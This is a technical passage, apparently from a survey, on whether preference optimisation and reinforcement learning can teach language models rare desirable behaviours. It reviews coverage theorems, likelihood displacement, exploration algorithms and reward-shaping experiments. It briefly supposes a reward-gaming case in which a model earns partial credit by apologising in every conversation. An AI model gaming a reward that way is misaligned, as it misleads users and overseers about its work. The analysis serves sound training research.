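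The opposite error matters more for rare desirable behaviour. Suppose the reference policy corrects the day count with probability 0.001, and a correction is worth 1.4 points more than a plain schedule, but the reward model scores the two equally. With beta at 0.1, the best policy under the true reward would correct the count 99.9 percent of the time, while the best policy under the learned reward still corrects it only 0.1 percent of the time. The learned reward's average squared error is only about 0.002, but the policy loses 0.71 points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the local coefficient here is at least about 1,000.

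Fresh samples would not correct either error, because they add no new labels. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its data compared with an explicit reward model. Song and colleagues hypothesise that a learned reward function may generalise better.

### Assumptions that real models break

Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so global coverage often technically holds, but with a coefficient so large that the guarantee is useless. Sampling settings such as top-p can remove even this guarantee.

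The theorems also assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the pairs, which is not true of borrowed data. They assume that preferences follow a single underlying reward, which excludes cases where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The result for reinforcement learning also assumes that training reaches the policy that exactly maximises the learned reward minus the penalty. Song and colleagues say that they analyse only the statistical side, not how an algorithm reaches that policy. The assumption is especially important for rare behaviour because a real training run has to sample a correction before it can reward one, even if its reward model is perfect.

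Researchers have looked for guarantees under single-policy coverage, which requires only that the data cover the best policy. An algorithm can achieve such a guarantee through pessimism, by assuming that responses with little data are worse than they look. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), the first such algorithms could not be implemented because they had to estimate the full range of reward functions consistent with the data and then optimise against the worst of them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO and proves a single-policy guarantee for it when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite. The amount of data it needs still grows exponentially with the largest reward.

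Pessimism would discourage the policy from moving probability to the third response in the counterexample, which helps if that response is harmful but is equally discouraging if it is desirable. If the best policy raises a behaviour's probability from one in a million to 55 percent, covering that policy takes a coefficient of 550,000, so even the weakest of these conditions is demanding for a rare behaviour. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, combines DPO with a KL penalty measured on fresh samples. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies how coverage can improve when the pairs are fresh as well.

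### When shared features fill the gap

In the counterexample, each response is unrelated to the others. A neural network uses the same weights for all responses, so training on a label for one also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Song and colleagues show with a small linear example that this can raise the probability of the best response even when the data omits it.

Each response in the paper's example has two features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In the payment schedule case, a plain reply could have features (1, 0), a reply that vaguely suggests checking the dates (½, ½), and a full correction (0, 1). Only the first two appear in the pairs. The paper gives the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the plain reply the best, but its conclusion requires the reverse order. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10.

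About 98.9 percent of labellers would prefer the vague reply to the plain one. From this, the model can learn that moving from (1, 0) to (½, ½) is worth 4.5 points. Moving on to the full correction at (0, 1) changes the features by the same amount, so the model adds another 4.5 points. If each response starts with probability one third and beta is 1, the full correction ends at 98.9 percent, the vague reply at 1.1 percent and the plain one at 0.01 percent. DPO has rightly made the preferred response in every pair less likely.

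Coverage here means that the features of the labelled responses span those of all the others, not that every response appears in the data. If the data contains the first two responses equally often, the linear coverage measure is 2 for each of them and 10 for the missing correction, for which the ordinary ratio of probabilities would be infinite.

Song and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They drew 10,000 preference pairs from 50 responses that did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. Song and colleagues also ran DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, using pairs that covered half of them. The average probability of the uncovered responses rose here too, but those responses could have any reward.

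This is the best theoretical reason to expect that a developer could train a rare behaviour without labelling it. It holds only if the features are right and the preference continues in the same direction beyond the data. If people liked a discreet hint but disliked a full admission, the labels on the first two replies would be the same, and DPO would still raise the probability of the full admission to 98.9 percent. A real network also learns its features instead of being given them, and they can change during training.

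### Probability that flows to common responses

If DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the linear example suggests that a better response may gain what they lose. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a less hopeful possibility they call the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of one response tends to concentrate probability on whichever response was already the most likely.

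The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. A training step that lowers the log probability of a rejected response reduces its score and raises the score of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability, so common responses gain the most. The table shows one such step, of size 1, for four possible responses, each with its own score.

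| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain schedule | 90% | 95.6% |
| Schedule with a comment | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Rejected reply | 1% | 0.16% |
| Correction | 0.1% | 0.043% |

The correction loses more than half its probability even though it isn't in the pair. The rejected reply's probability falls by less than one percentage point, so most of the probability that the plain schedule gains comes from replies that nobody rejected. Ren and Sutherland prove that this squeezing effect occurs in simple classifiers, and find that it is worse when the rejected response was already unlikely. They argue that this helps explain why DPO does worse on responses from other sources, which the model being trained would rarely write.

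The table omits the upward push on the preferred response. If responses were single words with independent scores, this push would cancel the side effect exactly, and only the scores of the two labelled responses would change. Longer responses diverge after some word, and from there the pushes act on different predictions, so they need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland say that the full interaction in language models is more complicated than their basic analysis, but in their DPO runs, none of the responses they tracked became more likely, including several that resembled the preferred or rejected one.

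Squeezing has nearly the opposite effect on a rare desirable behaviour from the one Song and colleagues' linear example predicts. Which effect is stronger depends on how the network relates the missing behaviour to the labelled responses, and the coverage theorems don't determine that.

### When preferred responses become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) say that likelihood displacement occurs when the average log probability of the preferred responses falls even though training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats displacement and squeezing as the same thing, but Razin and colleagues show that the probability can also go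 to a response with the opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, a single prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answers were one word long. They briefly fine-tuned models on the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact answer "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

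Razin and colleagues trace this to how models represent words. A model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The two words share a negative meaning, so the subtraction removes much of that meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

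As an invented example, let the vector for "No" be (−1, 0), for "Never" (−1.2, 0.5) and for "Yes" (1, 0). The difference between the first two is (0.2, −0.5). Adding this difference to the state changes the score of "No" by −0.2, "Never" by −0.49 and "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which matches the label, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score for how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback and trained models on separate groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The probability of the preferred responses fell further when the two responses were more similar, and rose in the group where they were least similar.

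They then tried to make two moderately safe models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, a judge model marked refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, and the rates fell similarly on test prompts. The models had written these responses themselves, so training on a model's own samples does not prevent this drop.

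Training on pairs in which both responses show a behaviour, or neither does, can change how common the behaviour is, even though these pairs contain no direct evidence about whether people want it. Counting only mixed pairs can therefore miss some of training's effect on the behaviour. Razin and colleagues trained models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and refusals became less common in both cases. The pairs of two non-refusals most closely resemble a dataset in which the desired behaviour never appears, but the comparison is imperfect because these models already refused most of the requests.

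Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate above its starting level. These pairs more often had one refusal and one non-refusal. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models caused no displacement. For these two models, the contrast within each pair mattered more than whether the model had written the responses. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign in that setting.

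## Theorems about training on fresh samples

Training on fresh samples gives a model repeated chances to write a correction that a fixed dataset lacks. Theorems about this kind of training concern both how many responses somebody must label and how many the model must generate. For a rare behaviour, the second number can be far larger.

### Waiting for a good response

In each round of online DPO, a labeller compares two new replies from the current model, and the model then trains on all the pairs collected so far. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration, because the model samples from itself and nothing encourages new kinds of reply. If the model corrects the day count in one reply out of a thousand, it takes about 500 rounds on average to sample the first correction.

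They use an example with one prompt and two possible responses to prove that this wait can make training fail. The reference policy gives the better response a very small probability, so online DPO may never sample it. In that case, every policy it produces scores at least an eighth of a point below the best one. The same happens to offline DPO and to versions that collect large batches.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, restate the result as a lower bound. In the worst case, the number of labels that online DPO needs grows at least as fast as the smaller of

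C and exp(R / beta),

where R is the maximum reward and C is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, meaning the largest ratio between its probability for a response and the reference policy's. With R at 1 and beta at 0.1, the second term is exp(10), or about 22,000.

The second term reflects the KL penalty, under which the best policy makes no response more than exp(R / beta) times as likely as the reference policy does. Suppose a correction earns 1, any other reply earns 0, and beta is 0.1. The table's last column shows how much score a model loses by staying at the reference policy.

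| Corrections under the reference policy | Corrections under the best policy | Coverage coefficient | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 100 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | 957 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.8% | 6,878 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 21,552 | 0.002 |

The coefficient levels off because the penalty keeps the rarest behaviours rare even under the best policy, so a model loses little if it never generates them. The number of possible wordings makes no difference, because the multiplier is the same for each wording.

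The figure of 22,000 describes a rate of growth, not a count of labels. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail for up to ½ × exp(1 / (8 × beta)) rounds, but only when beta is below about 0.087. This bound is six rounds at a beta of 0.05 and about 134,000 at a beta of 0.01. It grows exponentially as beta shrinks, but we can infer little from it about training at the values in the table.

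### After the first success

Fresh samples are much more useful once the behaviour has started to appear. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyses online DPO for linear softmax policies, which adjust the reference policy's probabilities by scoring each response with a weighted sum of fixed features. To reduce the error to e, online DPO needs about C × log(1/e) pairs, while any method restricted to pairs from the reference policy can need about C / e². C compares how widely the features vary under the two policies, and it can be much smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities. If C is 1,000 and e is 0.01, online DPO needs about 4,600 pairs and the restricted method can need about 10 million, ignoring constants.

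The faster rate applies only if each batch is larger than a threshold that grows with C. The first batch must therefore be big enough to contain some information about the target. Each update then moves the model to a region with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for methods that sample from the current best estimate without an exploration bonus. This is compatible with the lower bound for online DPO because exp(R / beta) is a constant for any fixed beta, so a theorem about how error falls as labels accumulate can absorb it. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) adds that greedy sampling ordinarily requires assuming diverse features. Payment schedules that differ only in layout would not meet this assumption.

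### A bonus for novelty

Xie and colleagues propose an algorithm called XPO that explores actively. It changes online DPO in two ways. One reply in each pair comes from the current model and the other from the reference policy, and the loss includes an extra term:

alpha × the sum of log probabilities that the new policy gives to the reference policy's replies so far.

Training minimises the loss, so this term lowers the probability of replies that the reference policy has already produced and raises the probability of others.

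Suppose every pair so far contains two plain schedules, and the reference policy gives corrections a total probability of 0.001. A new policy could halve the probability of every plain schedule and give the other 50 percent to corrections. Its DPO loss is the same as the reference policy's, because the relative probabilities of the labelled replies haven't changed. The extra term makes the new policy preferable. In the next round, about half of the current model's replies will contain a correction. DPO then keeps corrections common if labellers like them and makes them rare again if they don't.

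In the counterexample from Song and colleagues, the same gap in the DPO loss let probability drift to an unlabelled response. XPO deliberately uses that gap to shift probability, and the next round of labels shows whether the shift was good. Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism. With beta at 0.1, the new policy implies that a correction is worth 0.69 points more than a plain schedule, and the existing labels neither support nor contradict that difference.

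The bonus does not favour corrections in particular, so the probability could equally go to nonsense. The length of the search depends on coverability, which measures how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy the model might become. With only two possible responses, sampling each half the time gives a coefficient of 2, however rarely the reference policy produces the better one. The number of labels in Xie and colleagues' guarantee grows with coverability and with 1/e², where e is the error, but not with the reference policy's coverage. According to Foster and colleagues, the guarantee for linear softmax policies with d features is about d²/e² labels. With ten features and an error of 0.1, that would be about 10,000 labels, again ignoring constants.

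Xie and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with and without the bonus. The bonus raised the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 27.3 to 29.4, and on another, Arena-Hard, from 24.9 to 27.2. Xie and colleagues caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so these gains are weak evidence that the bonus helps. Both benchmarks measure general quality, so they don't show whether any rare behaviour became more common.

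### Fewer labels but not fewer samples

With XPO, the number of labels needed does not depend on the reference policy's coverage, but Foster and colleagues prove that the amount of computation needed still does. They count labels and samples separately. In their framework, an algorithm can obtain a response only by sampling from the reference policy or another linear softmax policy, and it receives the response's features with each sample.

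The theorem concerns a prompt with one hidden response that earns a high reward. An algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text, or draw a number of samples that grows with the smaller of C and exp(1 / (2 × beta)). This form of the result assumes a maximum reward of 1 and at least 1/beta³ features. To find the hidden response, the algorithm can try different settings of the feature weights until one makes the response likely, which takes exponentially many attempts when there are many features. It can also sample from the reference policy until the response appears, which takes about C attempts.

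The exponential term is about 148 at a beta of 0.1 and 22,000 at a beta of 0.05, so this theorem too is mainly about small values of beta. In practice, clever exploration can reduce the labelling required but not the computation. To find a correction that occurs once in a thousand replies, the model has to write about a thousand replies, even if labellers read only a few of them.

The bound covers only responses sampled from the policies in the framework, so it doesn't apply when a developer writes a correction by hand or takes one from another model. The theorem therefore matters most for behaviours that nobody has thought to ask for, or that people can recognise but can't produce.

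### Labelling only what looks new

Foster and colleagues also present SpannerSampling, an algorithm that needs few labels and a number of samples at most polynomial in C. Its first phase draws many pairs of replies from the reference policy and gives each pair a novelty score, which is high if the labels collected so far leave the difference in reward between the two replies uncertain. Only pairs that score above a threshold go to the labeller.

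Suppose one feature describes a schedule's layout and another whether the reply admits a mistake. After a few labels about layout, pairs that differ only in layout score low, and the algorithm skips them. The first pair in which a reply admits a mistake scores high because no earlier label concerned that feature. The number of features and the score threshold limit how large the set of labelled pairs, called a spanner, can grow. The developer can therefore sample ten times as many replies without needing ten times as many labels.

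In the second phase, the algorithm fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and uses it to choose further replies by rejection sampling. The reference policy generates drafts, and the algorithm keeps each with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward / beta). Where the spanner leaves the predicted reward too uncertain, the algorithm replaces it with zero. This stops the algorithm from favouring replies because of an unreliable prediction, and usually keeps the number of drafts per reply close to C.

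The guarantee can still require a very large number of drafts. With ten features, an error of 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and beta at 0.1, the formula gives about 10,000 labels. For a correction with a coverage coefficient of 957, the corresponding formula for samples gives nearly ten trillion drafts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could need fewer. The trained policy is also a procedure rather than a new set of network weights, so each answer it gives to a user can again take about a thousand drafts.

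The algorithm also works only for linear softmax policies. Training such a policy is roughly like training only the last layer of a network, and there is some evidence that fine-tuning a large model behaves similarly. But the algorithm must have access to features that distinguish a correction from a plain schedule, and the best policy must be expressible in terms of those features. Foster and colleagues consider the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

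### Why a better objective is not enough

Foster and colleagues prove that the simpler approach of keeping ordinary sampling and improving the training objective, as XPO does, cannot work efficiently in every case. They call an algorithm proper if it samples every response it labels from some policy in the linear softmax class. Any method that chooses its next policy by minimising a loss and then samples from that policy is proper, whatever the loss. SpannerSampling is improper because it filters its samples before labelling them.

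The proof builds an exploration problem out of a logic problem that computer scientists believe to be hard. Each response stands for one clause of a logical formula, and a policy's weights assign true or false to each variable. Unless the assignment satisfies a large share of the clauses, the policy nearly always produces the same useless response. Finding a policy worth sampling from therefore requires nearly solving the formula. Under a standard conjecture that such problems take exponential time, no proper algorithm can both use few labels and run in polynomial time. This holds even if the time limit is relaxed by a factor of exp(1 / beta), and SpannerSampling can meet that relaxed limit.

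XPO therefore has a good guarantee on the number of labels it needs but, in the worst case, no fast way to find the policy that its objective describes. Exploration bonuses like XPO's could still help in ordinary training, because natural prompts are unlikely to encode hard logic problems.

### Exploring one step at a time

All these coefficients compare probabilities of whole responses, which can make a moderately unusual response look extremely rare. If the best policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference policy does, the coefficient for the full response is 2²⁰, or about a million. The token-level coefficient, which is the largest ratio for any single token given the text before it, is only 2.

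Foster and colleagues show that a step-by-step version of SpannerSampling can replace the first coefficient with the second. It works backwards from the end of the response, collecting informative partial responses that it can return to and continue in different ways. Labellers still judge only complete responses. The result requires the best policy to be a linear softmax at every token, which a reward linear in the features doesn't guarantee. Foster and colleagues regard the method as a proof of concept because its sample count depends much more heavily on other quantities than SpannerSampling's does.

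Exploring step by step makes a correction much easier to reach if it is rare because each of its words is a little unlikely. It helps less when the correction must begin with one word that has a probability of 0.001, because the token-level coefficient is still close to 1,000.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find a related difference for reinforcement learning. They study linear models in which each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the starting model gives that response a probability of a, a version of policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning method, raises it to 1 − e with about

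(1/a + 1/e) / g²

reward checks, where g measures how clearly the features separate correct tokens from wrong ones. With e at 0.01 and g at 0.1, that is about 110,000 checks if a is 0.001 and 100 million if a is one in a million.

For prompts on which the starting model does no better than guessing, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the length of the response. In the worst case, provably, no other algorithm avoids this if it learns only whether the complete response was right. Process rewards, which are based on a check after every token, remove the exponential growth. In a simulation, prompts that started with a success probability near zero stayed there under rewards for the final result and improved under process rewards. Process rewards require a judge that can tell whether an unfinished response is on the right track. A judge might manage that for a proof, but it can't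 tell from the first few words of a payment schedule whether the reply will mention the wrong day count.

### The coverage profile

The coverage coefficient depends on the single worst response, so one very unlikely wording can make it enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that tolerates a few such cases. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from a target policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the model:

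coverage profile at N = P(target probability / model probability ≥ N).

Smaller values are better. When corrections start at one in a thousand, the best policy in the table corrects the day count 95.7 percent of the time, and each correction is 957 times as likely as under the reference policy. The profile is therefore 0.957 for any N up to 957 and zero for larger N.

Chen and colleagues prove that the profile determines how well best-of-N sampling works. When the number of samples is proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target policy by about the profile's value at N. In the example, best-of-100 would find a correction 9.5 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 63 percent and best-of-5,000 more than 99 percent, provided the selection step always recognises a correction. The link is less certain for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current methods can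 fail without coverage, but the minimum coverage these methods need is unknown.

A small KL divergence between the target policy and the model guarantees a good profile, because for any N of at least e (about 2.7)

coverage profile at N ≤ KL divergence / (log N − 1).

This bound can be very loose. In the example, the KL divergence is 6.4, so the bound is 0.50 when N is one million, but the true value is zero. The bound becomes even looser for long responses because the divergence generally grows with length. Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths in graphs and found that the KL divergence improved steadily while the profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

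### What pre-training misses

The coverage principle is the finding that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce a good coverage profile, even when the KL divergence is large or infinite. The paper illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads with a small probability p. The fitted model's probability of heads is the share of heads observed in n tosses. If n is smaller than 1/p, the data often contain no heads, and the model then gives heads a probability of zero. For p = 0.001, this happens 61 percent of the time with 500 tosses and 37 percent of the time with 1,000.

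The KL divergence from the true coin to this model is infinite. But the model fails only on heads, which make up 0.1 percent of tosses, so its coverage profile is 0.001 for every N, which is an excellent score.

That is reassuring for most purposes, but a rare desirable behaviour may be the part that the model has missed. If heads stands for correcting oneself, the model never does so, and neither best-of-N nor reinforcement learning on its own samples can recover the behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that if correct responses make up 10 percent of the training distribution, a profile of e leads to a shortfall of up to 10 × e on the task. By the same calculation, the shortfall can be 1,000 × e for a behaviour that makes up 0.1 percent, so a profile of 0.001 guarantees nothing.

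A real language model also learns from related text. Its training data may contain few conversations in which an assistant withdraws an earlier figure, but many in which people correct themselves. The coin example has no related outcomes, so it overstates the danger for behaviours that resemble something common.

Developers generally can't compute the profile for their own models, because it depends on the exact probabilities of the target distribution, which are unknown for human text. Distillation is an exception, because the model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues also propose choosing between saved versions of a model by a tournament. The developer compares each version with every other, measuring how often the other version gives a held-out text at least N times as much probability, and keeps the version whose highest rate is lowest. The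 tournament measures coverage of the held-out texts as a whole, so the chosen version could still almost never correct itself. For a behaviour that the developer can name, it is more direct to sample replies and count how many show it.

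## Experiments on what reinforcement learning can reach

The theorems do not establish how rare a behaviour can be before a model fails to learn it in an ordinary training run. Researchers can test this by changing the behaviour's starting probability before training. A larger group of experiments, mostly on mathematics and programming, tests whether reinforcement learning ever produces answers that the starting model could not have sampled.

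### A film line made common or rare

Clay and colleagues chose a behaviour that a computer can check exactly, which was writing a 14-word film line that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". They used three versions of each of four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The first was the model as released. The second was fine-tuned on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target line, to make the line more likely. The third was trained to make the line less likely, and never produced it in 10,000 samples.

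All twelve models then went through reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. A response earned a reward only if it contained the complete line, and it lost up to half of that reward for adding other text. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which the released and raised versions wrote the line.

| Model | Released, before | Released, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
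| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |

The four suppressed models stayed at 0.00 percent. Qwen2-7B gives the clearest comparison, because it learned the line almost perfectly when starting from 3.52 percent and not at all after suppression. Suppression may have changed more than the starting probability, but that probability probably made the difference, because the other three models learned little or nothing as released and learned the line well once its probability had been raised. Size did not compensate for a low starting probability, since the largest model did worst as released.

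The result for Qwen3-1.7B is unclear. The paper's table gives 10.0 percent after training, but its text says the model failed entirely, and an appendix describes the training reward as flat at zero. If the 10 percent is right, the line became about 20 times as common during training, and more common than it was in Qwen2-7B before training, so a longer run might have succeeded.

A measured rate of 0.00 percent in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03 percent, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 samples if training drew a million.

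Clay and colleagues also tried random rewards, which carry no information about which responses are good. On 100 mathematics prompts, these rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but cut OLMo 3's accuracy on school mathematics from 86 to about 32 percent. The proposed explanation is that a model produces its usual responses most often, so those responses receive most of the random rewards. On 10,000 varied prompts, OLMo 3's responses became more random instead, and its scores on all three benchmarks collapsed. If the explanation is right, noisy rewards on a narrow set of prompts can favour common behaviours over rare ones.

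### Credit for getting close

A dense reward gives partial credit, so a model can improve before it has succeeded once. For the film line, Clay and colleagues based the reward on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the response into the target:

reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text.

A response with one wrong letter in the 68-character line scores 0.985, whereas the sparse reward gives it nothing.

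With partial credit, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48 to 48.8 percent, nearly five times the rate it reached with sparse reward. Qwen2-1.5B rose only from 0.31 to 7.0 percent. Qwen3-8B still never wrote the line, and neither did any suppressed model. Partial credit can also leave a model producing near misses. The raised version of Qwen3-1.7B learned the exact line less well with partial credit than with sparse reward, probably because edit distance gives little extra reward for fixing the last few errors.

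The second task was a single problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factorises into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

Clay and colleagues defined five milestones on the way to the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A language model with 32 billion parameters judged which milestones each response had reached. The answer 118 earned 0.6 and the answer 117 earned 1. Responses lost 0.3 for repeating reasoning without making progress and 0.5 for not giving a final answer in the required format.

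Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.92 percent of samples. Training raised this to 10.2 percent with sparse reward and 92.2 percent with dense reward. Each figure comes from 128 samples, so the correct answers numbered 5, 13 and 118. The difference between the first two could partly be chance, but the advantage of dense reward is far too large to be. A version that started at 26.6 percent reached about 86 percent with either reward.

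The paper's results support a narrower claim than its conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviours with "vanishing support" in the starting model. The two clear successes involved behaviours with starting rates of about 0.5 and 4 percent. A behaviour with a rate of 3.92 percent would appear in 47 percent of groups of 16 samples, so it is uncommon but well within the model's reach. Dense reward helped only a little when the starting rate was 0.31 percent, and it didn't help at all at 0.00 percent.

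The suppressed version of the AIME model comes closest to testing the broader claim. It never gave the right answer with either reward, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. That is the most a response could earn without answering 117, either by passing all five milestones or by answering 118. Partial credit seems to have brought the model close to the answer, but it still had to sample 117 at least once to earn more.

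### Starting with no successes

Programming puzzles provide better evidence that training with partial credit can start from a success rate near zero. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by their coloured tape. They invented new puzzles and a new notation so that no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.023 percent.

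Training with a sparse reward, which required a program to pass every test case, made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases passed brought progress for about 100 steps, but fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed them all. Sun and colleagues succeeded by warming up the model on partial credit and then switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps fewer than 1 percent of programs passed, and then the rate rose abruptly until the model solved all the test puzzles. With 768 programs per step, those 450 steps produced about 346,000 programs, so even a success rate of 0.01 percent would have produced about 35 programs to reward.

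Test cases can measure progress even if no program has ever passed them all. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) show in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* that some other dense rewards can't do this. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes, and asked for the path from the centre to a particular end point. The model never found a correct path. One of the methods they tried, VinePPO, scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by having the model finish the answer several times. When every attempt fails, every step scores zero, so the reward is as sparse as before.

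Another method has a second model finish the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh used second models that could solve the task about 65 or 85 percent of the time, so many steps earned credit. The model in training still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. A method that encourages varied responses also failed. All these methods worked on a smaller network where the model initially succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

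The model learned the hard task only when half its training examples were networks with five branches of five nodes, some of which it could already solve. Other easy examples didn't work. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model often explored only two branches on the hard task too. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In an easier version of the payment schedule case, the user might remark that the total looks odd. By analogy, training on such conversations could teach the model to correct itself in general, or to do so only when somebody expresses doubt.

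### Partial credit for admitting an error

A developer could try to write a similar scheme for the payment schedule. A reply might earn 0.1 for returning to the earlier day count, 0.2 more for counting again, 0.3 more for finding that 44 is wrong, and the rest for telling the user and using 45. Another language model could probably apply these rules. But the developer can write the rules only because they already know that 44 is wrong, just as the AIME scheme relied on knowing the right answer and the most likely wrong one. In ordinary conversations, nobody has marked the errors. Planting known errors in conversations would avoid this problem, but the model would then learn from artificial mistakes.

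The intermediate steps also need to be worth rewarding. Half a proof does no harm, but a reply that silently rechecks the day count is no more useful than a plain schedule, and one that apologises for a correct figure is worse. If apologies earn partial credit, a model can get it by apologising in every conversation. Edit distance would be an even worse measure because it would reward similarity to one particular wording of an admission.

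To write a partial-credit scheme, people must therefore already know which behaviour they want, be able to recognise each stage of it, and have conversations in which they know where the errors are. They could often write a finished example of the behaviour just as easily. Partial credit helps least with behaviours that people would welcome but nobody has thought to ask for.

### One attempt and hundreds of attempts

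For reasoning models, the dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on up to six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and on problems that include images.

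The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

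Training can raise the average success rate for one attempt while lowering average pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts, and training raises the first to 90 percent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent, while average pass@128 falls from 99.9 to 50 percent.

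Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models reached correct answers by guessing. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they picked out the problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time and read every response with a correct answer. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one response contained valid reasoning for 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found that the starting model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's responses to two AIME problems. They conclude that the training made existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones.

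The pattern persisted across six reinforcement learning algorithms. Drawing 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly. A KL penalty of strength 0.001 greatly lowered pass@128 but changed pass@1 little. Distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@k above the starting model's at every k tested.

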